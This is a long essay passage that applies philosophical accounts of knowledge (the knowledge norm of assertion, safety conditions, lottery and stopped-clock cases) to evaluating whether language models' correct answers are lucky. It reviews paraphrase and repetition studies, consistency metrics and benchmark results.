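People also judge a speaker by more than the truth of what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out Timothy Williamson's view that one must assert only what one knows. This would explain why "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd even though it could be true, and why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to someone who never claimed to know anything. Many people also think it is wrong to say flatly, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. The speaker is very likely to be right but doesn't know.

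By this standard, a model shouldn't state June 24 as a fact when it is guessing the day. It also shouldn't name the capital as a painter's birthplace just because nine in ten of the country's painters come from there.

The main rival is the truth norm, under which one must assert only what is true. It fits correctness-only scoring well, because a lucky correct answer doesn't break the rule. Matthew Weiner, who defends the norm, points out that people properly make predictions without knowing they will come true. But the truth norm doesn't explain the lottery and barking-dog examples by itself, so Weiner also relies on Paul Grice's principles of conversation. One of these is not to say things without adequate evidence, which a blind guess violates.

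Many philosophers think the knowledge norm is too strict. Smith, in Gettier's example, had good evidence for her conclusion about the coins, and it seems harsh to say she shouldn't have told anyone. Defenders of the norm reply that she broke the rule but had a good excuse. Their critics object that this just introduces a second sense of what is proper. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, goes further, arguing that the norm people actually enforce doesn't even require truth.

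Early experimental evidence suggests a norm between these views. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris. Most disliked a guessed answer from the employee, even when it was right. They accepted a wrong answer if the employee had a good reason for it, such as knowing that the flight usually left from that gate. From a chatbot, they accepted only correct information. The results suggest that people want chatbots to be right, but don't show whether being right by luck is enough. The website of HERA, a European network of research funders, lists the project's papers comparing chatbots with human speakers as in preparation.

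It is also unclear whether norms of assertion apply to language models at all. *AI assertion* argues that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models trained only to predict text don't meet the first requirement.

Models also might not adopt the knowledge norm without further training. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined what models expect a speaker named Robin to say about whether a skywalk is safe. Nearly all the models judged it acceptable for Robin to assert what she believed, even when her evidence supported the opposite. But the experiment tested what models expect of a speaker, which may differ from how they answer questions themselves.

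Even if the knowledge norm is right, an evaluation could still give credit for a lucky answer. The norm forbids stating a guess as a fact, so the evaluation could accept "probably June 24" and penalize only an unqualified "June 24."

### When the test differs from ordinary use

Even a perfectly accurate average describes only the questions in the test. Suppose one model has learned the birthplaces of 90% of the painters in a benchmark, and another names the capital every time and is right about 90% of them. If users mostly ask about provincial painters, only 40% of whom were born in the capital, the second model's accuracy on those questions falls to 40%. The first may also do worse on obscure painters, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how many were born in the capital. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which have to keep working after a company moves its database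 or changes its data format.

Scoring only correctness encourages developers to train models to guess, and it can also mislead them when they choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 1,000 items, and each version has a 60% chance of answering any given item correctly. The highest score will probably be about 63%, though the version that earned it is no better than the others. Luck averages out for a model chosen in advance, but a developer who picks the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck.

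Progress may also be slower on qualities that the scores leave out. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably, while consistency between runs had improved little. They think the gains in calibration and safety suggest deliberate optimization. This is weak evidence about incentives, since consistency may be harder to improve. Adding reliability to the score wouldn't remove the problem. A model that always repeats the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability measures too.

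A defender of correctness-only scoring could reply that better questions would address both problems. If evaluators drew questions at random from those users ask, kept them secret and replaced them regularly, a shortcut would earn points only as often as it gave users correct answers. Developers who trained toward the score would then be training models to answer users correctly. Retesting the winning version on new questions would also show how much of its lead was luck.

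This would solve much of the problem, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend replacing fixed test sets with tests that can generate new variations. But what people ask changes over time, and it differs so much between groups that no single sample suits every user of a general-purpose model. Someone also has to find reference answers, because real questions come without them. And even with a perfect sample, A and B would both score 60% unless the evaluator asked each question more than once.

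## Safety as a condition on knowledge

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether a correct answer could easily have been wrong. Many philosophers apply the same idea to knowledge. They hold that a belief can be knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been mistaken when forming it in the same way.

Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows how the condition works. A woman looks at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon. She doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but if she had looked at 11:59, she would still have believed it was noon. Zhao (2021), in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, compares her with someone who reads a working clock, whose belief is safe because that person believes it is noon only when it is noon.

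### What "could easily" means

Philosophers usually explain "could easily" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is close, or a "close case", if a small change to the actual one would have brought it about. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines someone hanging off the side of a penthouse. One slip of the hand would mean death, so the fatal fall happens in a close world. For someone watching television in the lounge, any world with a fatal fall is much further away.

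Nobody has a precise rule for how similar a possible situation must be to the actual one to count, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives some guidance. Moments just before or after the actual one can count, which is why someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Situations with a different past can also count. A shopper who sees red shoes under red lights doesn't know they are red if the shop could easily have put out white ones, which would have looked red too.

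Safety doesn't require a person to form the belief in every close case. A pedestrian who sees a car coming might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead, but then she would have had no belief about the car, rather than a false one. Similarly, if a model answers "June 24" on some runs and "I don't know" on the rest, its answer can still be safe.

### Three versions of the condition

In Ernest Sosa's 1999 version of the condition, a belief is safe when it would be true if the person held it. He takes this to mean that the belief must be true in every close case where the person holds it by the same method. An error in even one of these cases makes the belief unsafe, but errors about other matters don't count.

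Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". This condition also allows no errors in close cases, but it counts more kinds of error, including false beliefs about similar matters formed in similar ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat's first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second says that America is a province of Australia. The first belief is true, but it isn't safe, because Pat could easily have drawn a false sentence. Williamson doesn't offer safety as a recipe for identifying knowledge, because deciding which cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we think the person knows.

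*Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) quotes Duncan Pritchard's 2007 version of the safety condition, which requires a belief formed in the same way to be true in most nearby cases and in all the very close ones. This follows from Pritchard's view that luck comes in degrees. You are luckier if a sniper's bullet misses you by a centimeter than by a meter, and similarly an error in a very close case matters more than one in a slightly more distant case.

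### Safety and high probability

Suppose you hold one of ten million lottery tickets. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You conclude from the odds that your ticket lost, and it did. Many philosophers would say you didn't know it had lost. Yet someone who reads the winning number in a respected newspaper does know that number, even if such newspapers misprint one number in 100,000 and the reader is therefore a hundred times more likely than you to be wrong.

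Safety explains why you can know that your lottery ticket lost by reading the result in a newspaper, but not by considering the odds. The ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so a belief based on the odds could easily have been false. A respected newspaper takes care to print the right number, so more would have to go wrong for it to mislead you. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds, and you would say the friend didn't know it had lost.

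Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, distinguishes between how close an error is and how often it occurs among the close cases. To exclude lottery beliefs, a safety theory has to treat a single close error as ruling out knowledge, however improbable that error is. If a belief only had to be true in the great majority of close cases, ticket holders would know they had lost. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, calls safety "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it depends on which errors are close, not on how likely they are.

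The strict rule may exclude too much, however, including beliefs you might count as knowledge, such as the belief that a letter you posted last week has arrived. Letters occasionally slip behind a sorting machine, and that too would have taken only a small change. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that current safety theories can't exclude lottery beliefs without also excluding ordinary knowledge of this kind, and that Pritchard's solution fails.

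Ochoa objects, conversely, that some lottery beliefs are safe. In Ochoa's imaginary lottery, each planet in a federation chooses one digit of the winning number through a process lasting nearly five thousand years. One planet waits for fungus to grow into the shape of a digit on platforms of 16,000 square kilometers each. A different winner would have required changes on a planetary scale, so Annie's belief that her ticket lost is true in all close cases. But she based it only on the odds, and she seems to know no more than any other ticket holder. One could reply that a single spore landing elsewhere might have changed a digit. Ochoa's clearest example is a ticket with every digit wrong, which could have won only if things had gone differently on every planet.

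### A calculator that is right by chance

Another problem comes from beliefs that could not have been false. In Pritchard's example, Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces random answers, and gets 156. Mathema was lucky to get the right answer, but 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so there is no close case in which Mathema believes this and is wrong, and the belief is safe by Sosa's definition.

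Benchmark questions raise a similar problem. Mohammed Racim could have been born on another day, but his birthday is the same every time an evaluator runs the model. The answer "June 24" is therefore always right, whether the model learned the date or guessed. Only the model's answer can vary between runs, so the evaluator has to count other answers to the same question, such as "July 3".

Pritchard and Williamson answer the Mathema problem in much the same way. Pritchard's later version of the safety condition covers every belief the method produces in close cases, including false ones such as 12 × 13 = 157. Williamson's version covers close propositions that the person believes on a similar basis. Mathema's belief is unsafe under both versions, but both require a way to decide which other beliefs count.

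Sven Bernecker's example of a soccer bar shows why this is difficult. Mia asks a customer about a game and learns that it ended in a tie. The bar's customers always know who won or whether a game was tied, but they often get the score wrong. This customer could easily have told Mia a score instead, leaving her with a false belief, yet she seems to know that the game was a tie. A safety theorist could reply that only false answers to exactly the same question make a belief unsafe. Mia's belief would then count as knowledge, and Mathema's still would not.

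Zhao argues that no such choice works in every case. Roger asks his friend Novak whether the British intelligence service MI6 secretly keeps human brains in vats and feeds them false experiences. Novak works there and is reliable on every other topic, but he wrongly believes that MI6 does this. To protect the secret, he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger now has a true belief only because Novak's lie canceled out Novak's mistake. The belief is still safe, because MI6 lacks the technology in every close case and everything else Novak tells Roger is true. A safety theorist could classify the belief as unsafe by counting a related error that Roger could easily have made, believing that Novak was sincere.

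But counting that error causes a problem in another case, which Zhao adapts from Jennifer Lackey. A creationist teacher gives accurate lessons on evolution because she recognizes that the scientific evidence supports it. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her students seem to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but they could easily have formed the false belief that she was sincere. If that kind of error counts, the students don't know that humans evolved this way, and if it doesn't, Roger's lucky belief is safe.

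This is a bigger problem for a definition of knowledge than for an evaluation, which can be useful even if it misclassifies some imaginable cases. But an evaluator still has to decide which related questions to ask, and the safety condition doesn't specify which ones.

Some lucky beliefs are safe even when errors in related beliefs count against safety. Collin imagines Gullible Joe, who believes whatever a toy fortune-telling ball shows him. Unknown to Joe, this ball shows only necessary truths. Trusting it never gives him a false belief, but he doesn't seem to know the things he believes because of it.

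Avram Hiller and Ram Neta reach a similar result with an ordinary fact, in an example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent and would not win a Grammy in any close case. Smith's conclusion is therefore safe, but he is right only by luck.

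The model that dates the births of George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry three years too late is in the same position if it always makes that mistake. Repeating the question about their age gap won't reveal the mistake, but asking for the two birth years will.

### Knowledge that could easily have been wrong

Other critics deny that knowledge requires safety at all. In a case from Guindon's *Luck and normative achievements* (2025), Fahim arrives at a gallery for his birthday party, sees the red walls, and believes they are red. His friend Efe had meant to paint them white and light them with red spotlights. She gave up the plan only because a store clerk sold her blue paint by mistake. If the clerk had sold her the right paint, Fahim would have seen white walls under red light and wrongly believed they were red. Guindon thinks Fahim clearly knows the walls are red, although his belief is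 unsafe.

Juan Comesaña's Halloween case is similar. Juan asks Judy for directions to Andy's party, and she gives them correctly. But Juan almost came dressed as Michael, whom Andy didn't want there. If he had, Judy would have called Andy, Andy would have moved the party to Adam's house, and her directions would have been wrong. Christoph Kelp doubts that this possibility is close, because so much else would also have been different. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, replies that the number of differences doesn't settle how close a possibility is. The differences here all follow from Juan's costume, just as a nuclear war could follow from a president pressing one button.

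Grundmann defends safety in another way, by arguing that a method of forming a belief can include external conditions, such as those in which someone observes a thing. On this view, looking at a wall in ordinary light and under red spotlights could be different methods, so the spotlights would not affect whether Fahim's actual belief is safe.

Guindon also argues that at least some knowledge is an achievement, meaning a success through ability, and that other achievements can survive this kind of luck. In Guindon's example, Danny rescues her dog from a burning house while the elderly couple next door are out. She does the right thing for the right reasons and deserves credit. If the couple had been home, she would still have saved the dog instead of them, which would have been wrong. Guindon concludes that if her action deserves credit even though it could easily have been wrong, we should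 expect that a belief can be knowledge even though it could easily have been false, unless someone gives a principled reason to treat the two differently.

He adds that the usual argument for safety is circular. It often relies on the example of Henry, who looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and correctly believes he sees a barn. Many philosophers say Henry lacks knowledge because he could easily have been wrong, and then use the example to show that knowledge requires safety. People's intuitions about the example also differ. In one study Guindon cites, older participants were less willing than younger ones to say that people in such cases have knowledge.

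These are strong objections to the claim that all knowledge is safe. They matter less for evaluations, because someone who tests a model wants to predict its later answers, not give it credit for past ones. If Fahim's friends often used colored spotlights, his beliefs about wall colors would be unreliable, even if he knew the wall's color on this occasion.

### Choosing the method

Safety theorists have to hold the method of forming a belief fixed, or the condition gives the wrong results. Guindon gives the example of correctly guessing that Anna is a Libra. Normally you would have asked her, and she would have told you the truth, so you would have been right anyway. The belief looks unsafe only when we restrict the close cases to those in which you guess.

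It isn't clear how narrowly to describe a method. If the method is just "looking", someone who sees a pencil right in front of them might not count as knowing it is there, because they could mistake it for something else from far away. Williamson prefers very narrow descriptions, and counts seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases for belief. But a narrow enough description can make any true belief safe. For example, Mathema's method might be described as "using the calculator at the moment it happens to show 156".

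Grundmann considers a clock that works for only one minute a day. He says that someone who looks at it during that minute doesn't learn the time, because people who look at a clock intend to use one that works all day, and in this case their intention determines the method. That suggests describing a model's method by what its users think they are relying on. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description of a method the generality problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

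### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

In 2026 Pritchard applied safety to generative AI, the kind of system that produces text or images. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome you rely on it for is safe, and trust involves reliance.
2. Something can succeed nearly every time and still be unsafe.
3. Knowledge also requires safety.
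4. Generative AI is reliable, in the sense of usually being accurate, but it is unsafe.
5. Therefore, simply trusting generative AI is not a route to knowledge.

The argument mainly concerns the trust we place in objects. Pritchard thinks trusting a person as an informant also requires them to tell us what they believe. By that standard, even Lackey's creationist teacher isn't trustworthy, and generative AI can't qualify because it doesn't understand or believe what it produces. AI might still deserve the kind of trust we place in a car or a parachute.

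To show that reliability isn't enough, Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing every time. We wouldn't trust it, because it could easily fail to open. He adds that skydivers carry a second parachute so that they couldn't easily be left without one that opens, not because the first is unreliable.

But the example doesn't clearly separate safety from probability. Most people would refuse to jump with a 1% chance of the parachute failing, no matter how the parachute worked. If two parachutes each open 99% of the time and fail independently, the second also cuts the chance of total failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The lottery is a better example, because the chance of error is tiny and many people still deny that the ticket holder knows the ticket will lose.

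Pritchard cites two kinds of errors as evidence that generative AI is unsafe. Models sometimes make things up, including sources, and usually back down when a user challenges them. He takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". A model usually gives true answers because it was trained to imitate expert responses, but it is not concerned with truth, so it can easily give false ones. Systems that describe images can also make serious errors after changes to a few pixels that people can't see.

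These errors don't show that AI's correct answers could easily have been wrong. Model A in the earlier example makes as many errors as model B, but its correct answers never change. Pritchard reports no measurements of how often current models' correct answers change.

The image errors, for which Pritchard cites a 2019 paper, are also weak evidence about ordinary questions. Whether an altered image is a close case depends on what "close" means. According to 3:16 AM's *john hawthorne maps out williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*, some safety theorists define closeness by similarity, and others by danger, chance or what is normal. An image with a few altered pixels is very similar to the original, but it is unlikely to turn up by accident if an attacker has to search for the pixels that fool the system.

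Pritchard also judges generative AI as a whole, while he judges the newspaper only on its lottery results. A newspaper that checks those results carefully can be safe about them even if it often misspells names. It would be fairer to ask whether a particular model is safe on a particular kind of question, such as the capitals of countries. The repeated tests described earlier suggest that the answer varies. GPT-5.1 was unstable on most questions about a scientific simulator, while Grok 4 was right again on most of the SimpleQA questions it had answered correctly the first time.

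Pritchard could reply that users can't tell a chatbot's stable answers from its lucky ones. Someone who believes everything the chatbot says is using the same method for both, and that method could easily lead to a false belief. So an answer can be safe for the model while the user's belief in it is not. This is a good argument against trusting a chatbot on everything, but it doesn't show that every correct answer could easily have been wrong.

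Pritchard agrees that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they don't rely on it alone. A user who gets Racim's birthday from a chatbot and then confirms it in a museum catalog can know the date. Pritchard also allows that developers might make future systems safe enough to trust.

### Close cases for a language model

To test a model for safety, an evaluator has to decide what to hold fixed and what to vary. The trained model should stay fixed. A different training run might have missed the page with Racim's birthday, but that doesn't rule out knowledge. The bank teller could also have missed the robber's face, and she still knew who he was.

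The simplest variation is to run the same question again. Another run may differ only in the random numbers used to choose the words, which makes it a very close case, like another draw of the same lottery. A strict safety theory then has the awkward result that the answer "June 24" is unsafe even if the model gives it on 99.9% of runs, because it gives another date on the rest. Passing a strict test also depends on how many times the evaluator asks. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting five runs in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting a hundred.

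An evaluator therefore has to accept some rate of error, which makes safety partly a matter of probability. Safety still differs from an ordinary benchmark score because it concerns the chance of error on one question rather than the average across all questions.

Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always chooses the most likely next word should give the same answer each time, even if it is only a guess. Repeating the question is then like looking at the stopped clock again within the same minute. We may discover that the answer was a guess only when we change the wording, context or question.

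Whether a different wording is a close case depends on the user. Someone typing into a chatbot could just as easily ask "When was Racim born?" as "What is Racim's date of birth?" But if a company's software always uses the first wording, the company can learn little from the model's answer to the second about the answers it will get.

The same is true of context, meaning the other text the model receives with the question. Many users ask about something else first, so an unrelated earlier question is usually a close case. A document containing a deliberately false birthday is more like Efe's red spotlights. Such documents matter for a model that reads unfamiliar websites, but much less for one that reads only a company's own records.

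Evaluators can also ask related questions, such as when other Algerian painters were born. If the model answers "June 24" for all of them, it probably didn't know Racim's birthday. But if it gives various wrong dates for the others, it may still have learned his, just as Mia can know that a game was a tie even if the people in the bar are unreliable about scores. Evaluators who change the facts so that a different answer is correct are testing sensitivity, which is a different condition from safety.

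Philosophers haven't agreed on which cases are close, so evaluators have to decide, and the best guide is how people will use the model. A hospital that always asks about drug doses in the same format mainly needs to know whether the answers change between runs. The makers of a public benchmark can't predict how everyone will phrase a question, so they have reason to include many wordings and contexts. They could adapt Pritchard's two levels by requiring almost perfect accuracy across repeated runs and trivial rewordings, and allowing a few errors under larger changes.

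Developers benefit when fewer variations count, because their models will look safer. Evaluators should therefore choose the variations before seeing the results and publish them with the score. Otherwise, one evaluator could call an answer safe after repeating the question, another could call it unsafe after rewording the question, and readers wouldn't know that the two had tested different things.

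## Testing answers with paraphrases and repetition

An evaluator can check whether a correct answer was lucky by asking the question again or by rewording it. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) picked 128 people from Wikipedia and asked several language models for each person's date of birth in 32 slightly different ways. Some versions said "precise" and others "exact", and some didn't capitalize the first letter. They reduced the randomness in the models' answers as far as they could, so that any difference between answers would come from the wording.

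When Jacomy and Borra ran the test in 2023, GPT-4 did best, giving the right date 54.4% of the time. When all 32 versions produced the same date, it was right 90.8% of the time, so someone who didn't know any of the birthdays could have used consistency to find the answers most likely to be right. But Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about only one of them.

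Elazar, Kassner and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) and found that models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to reworded factual questions. Later researchers have checked their paraphrases more strictly and tested models that give free-form answers.

### How a paraphrase test works

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, a separate study from their comparison of more than twenty models, tested 13 models in five steps:

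1. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each question several times. The instructions asked for a particular change, such as reordering the clauses or sounding more polite, and ruled out any change in meaning. They dropped paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
2. They checked that each paraphrase meant the same as the original. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other. A paraphrase had to pass both checks.
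3. They asked the model every version of the question, with its randomness turned off.
4. They graded every answer. On factual questions, four language models labeled the answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed.
5. They compared the labels across all the versions of each question.

The second step matters because a paraphrase that changes the question can make a stable model look unstable. Five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions to test the automatic checks. They agreed with the checks on 96.9% of the pairs from SimpleQA and at least 92% of those from each other benchmark.

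### Separating randomness from wording

Suppose an evaluator asks a model "When was Racim born?" and "What is Racim's date of birth?" once each, and only the first answer is right. The model may always get the first wording right and the second wrong, or it may have a 50% chance on both because it picks its words partly at random. Asking each question ten times would usually show which is true. In the first case, the model would get all ten right on the first question and none on the second, while in the second case it would get about five right on each.

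We can also put numbers on the two sources of variation. Count a correct answer as 1 and any other answer as 0. Let p_w be the model's chance of being right under wording w, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. If we pick a wording at random and ask it once, the variance of the result is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first term on the right is the variance from randomness in the answers, and the second is the variance from the wording. In the Racim example, p̄ is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25 whether the wording or randomness is responsible. All of it falls in the second term if the wording is responsible, and in the first if randomness is.

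*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a similar formula to separate differences between questions from differences between repeated answers to the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also separates out differences caused by wording. This helps an evaluator decide whether to collect more questions, wordings or repeated answers. Asking "When was Racim born?" a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often the model answers that wording correctly, but little information about the other wording.

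Repetition alone can show that a model's correct answers to hard questions are unreliable. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received 100 difficult questions 20 times each. It was right in 294 of the 2,000 runs, or 15%, but it got 44 of the questions right at least once. On those 44, it was right in a third of its runs on average. With one run per question, the model would have scored about 15 points, and which questions it got right would have depended partly on luck.

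Repetition reveals much less on questions that a model nearly always gets right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models the American law school admission test and collected five answers to each question. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of them, and the leading models made the same few errors in every run. The paper calls such errors deterministic, but its results on a larger set of 1,037 questions suggest that many were not. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of those questions, and taking the most common of its five answers corrected 18 of them.

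### Average, strict and best-case accuracy

Once an evaluator has several graded answers to each item, there are different ways to turn them into a score. Suppose there are N items with n wordings each, including the original. Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers wording j of item i correctly, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- Average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ c_ij, the share of all answers that are correct.
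- Strict accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c_ij, the share of items the model gets right under every wording.
- Best-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ c_ij, the share of items it gets right under at least one wording.

The flip rate concerns only the items a model gets right in their original wording. It is the share of those items for which "correct" is no longer the most common result once the paraphrases are included:

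Flip rate = (items right originally but not by the most common result) / (items right originally)

Suppose a model answers three items in five wordings each, and gets five wordings of the first item right, three of the second and one of the third. Its average accuracy is 9/15, or 60%, its strict accuracy is 33% and its best-case accuracy is 100%. If it got the original wording of all three items right, including the third, where it got no other wording right, an ordinary benchmark would give it a perfect score. The flip rate would be one in three.

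Strict accuracy becomes more demanding as evaluators add wordings. If a model has an 87% chance of answering an item correctly under each wording, and the results are independent, it has about a 50% chance (0.87⁵) of getting all five wordings right and about a 25% chance of getting all ten right. Two strict scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same number of wordings.

Strict accuracy adds information because the results for different wordings usually aren't independent. As with models A and B, the same average can hide very different patterns. A model that averages 87% over five wordings would also have a strict accuracy of 87% if it always failed the same items, but about 50% if it had an independent 87% chance of answering each item correctly under each wording. Its strict accuracy could be as low as 35% if it missed each failed item under just one wording.

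Best-case accuracy has the opposite problem, because every extra wording gives a guessing model another chance to be right. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what a model has learned but can't always retrieve. They point out that someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. That argument is strong for a full date of birth but weaker for a fact the model partly knows. If a model has narrowed an answer down to ten candidates and independently picks one at random for each of ten wordings, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once.

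### Stable scores and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested reworded questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for factual knowledge, and from GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. Rewording changed average accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and by 7.3 at most. But the result for a question's original wording differed from its most common result across the wordings on up to 23% of the questions, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results.

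Both of these maximums come from small models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and some of the inconsistency doesn't involve correct answers. On the factual benchmarks, a model also counts as inconsistent if it gives a wrong answer to one wording and declines another. Qwen 3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47% of its SimpleQA items but got only 2.4% of them right under any wording, so nearly all of its inconsistency was between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

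The results for correct answers are more relevant to luck. These are the SimpleQA figures for the four OpenAI models in the study, in percent:

| Model | Original wording | Average | Strict | Best case | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 41.5 |

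GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right in their original wording but only 25% right in every wording, so it missed at least one paraphrase of about a third of the questions it had originally got right. That share was about 62% for GPT-4o and about 77% for GPT-3.5. The flip rates are lower because a wrong answer to one paraphrase isn't enough to change the most common result.

GPT-4.1's results also show that a model's score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers switch between right and not right. Of the roughly 400 questions it originally got right, about 45 were no longer right when graded by the most common result, while about 46 others went from not right to right. The gains and losses nearly canceled out, so its score moved by only 0.1 points.

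GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the questions in their original wording and 63.6% of the paraphrases, so some of its correct answers probably became "I don't know" rather than errors. Strict accuracy counts both as failures, but occasional abstentions don't make an answer unsafe. An evaluator interested in safety should therefore also report how often correct answers became wrong ones.

Some of the instability also came from imperfect paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's original and most common results differed fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. For the weaker Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases may therefore account for much of the small instability that remains in a strong model.

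Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning, the strict accuracy of Qwen 3 32B rose from 44.1% to 69.8% on TruthfulQA but fell from 1.6% to 0.8% on SimpleQA. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to improve answers by telling models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of the seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, though this seems to be partly because some of them guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no extra errors, which is better evidence that the paraphrases helped it recall facts.

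### Newer models and other kinds of rewording

In a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found bigger effects on scores. They wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The ranking is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% (about chance) to 87%, and a small change in scores can't reverse the order of models that far apart.

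Rankings look less stable among models of more similar ability. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) made small changes to benchmark questions, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these shifts in ranking were small, though. Depending on the type of change, the correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from about 0.63 to 0.96, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

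Romanou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which are stronger than any of the 13 models in the study by Faghih and colleagues. The figures below are the average drops in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
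| Added context, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Extra characters around the question | 1.87 | 0.77 |

Paraphrases hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's scores, while typos and similar changes lowered them by several points. GPT-5 did worse, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might be more stable in ordinary use. The researchers suspect that a language model's paraphrases can make questions easier by standardizing the language. If so, a test that uses only machine-written paraphrases will underestimate how much real users' wording matters.

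These drops are changes in average accuracy, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. Romanou and colleagues come closer to this by splitting the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight models. These shares include the effect of typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, and may include some random variation because each version ran only once.

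In specialized systems too, average scores can stay the same while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of diseased tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed the answer for 8% to 23% of the questions. Two doctors using such a system could get different answers about the same tissue because they phrased a question differently.

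Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in 13 languages on 800 facts linked to particular countries. Several models correctly said that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but got it wrong in English. Meta's Llama-3-70B, which did best on the paper's combined measure, got 2.4% of questions wrong in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% wrong in other languages. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

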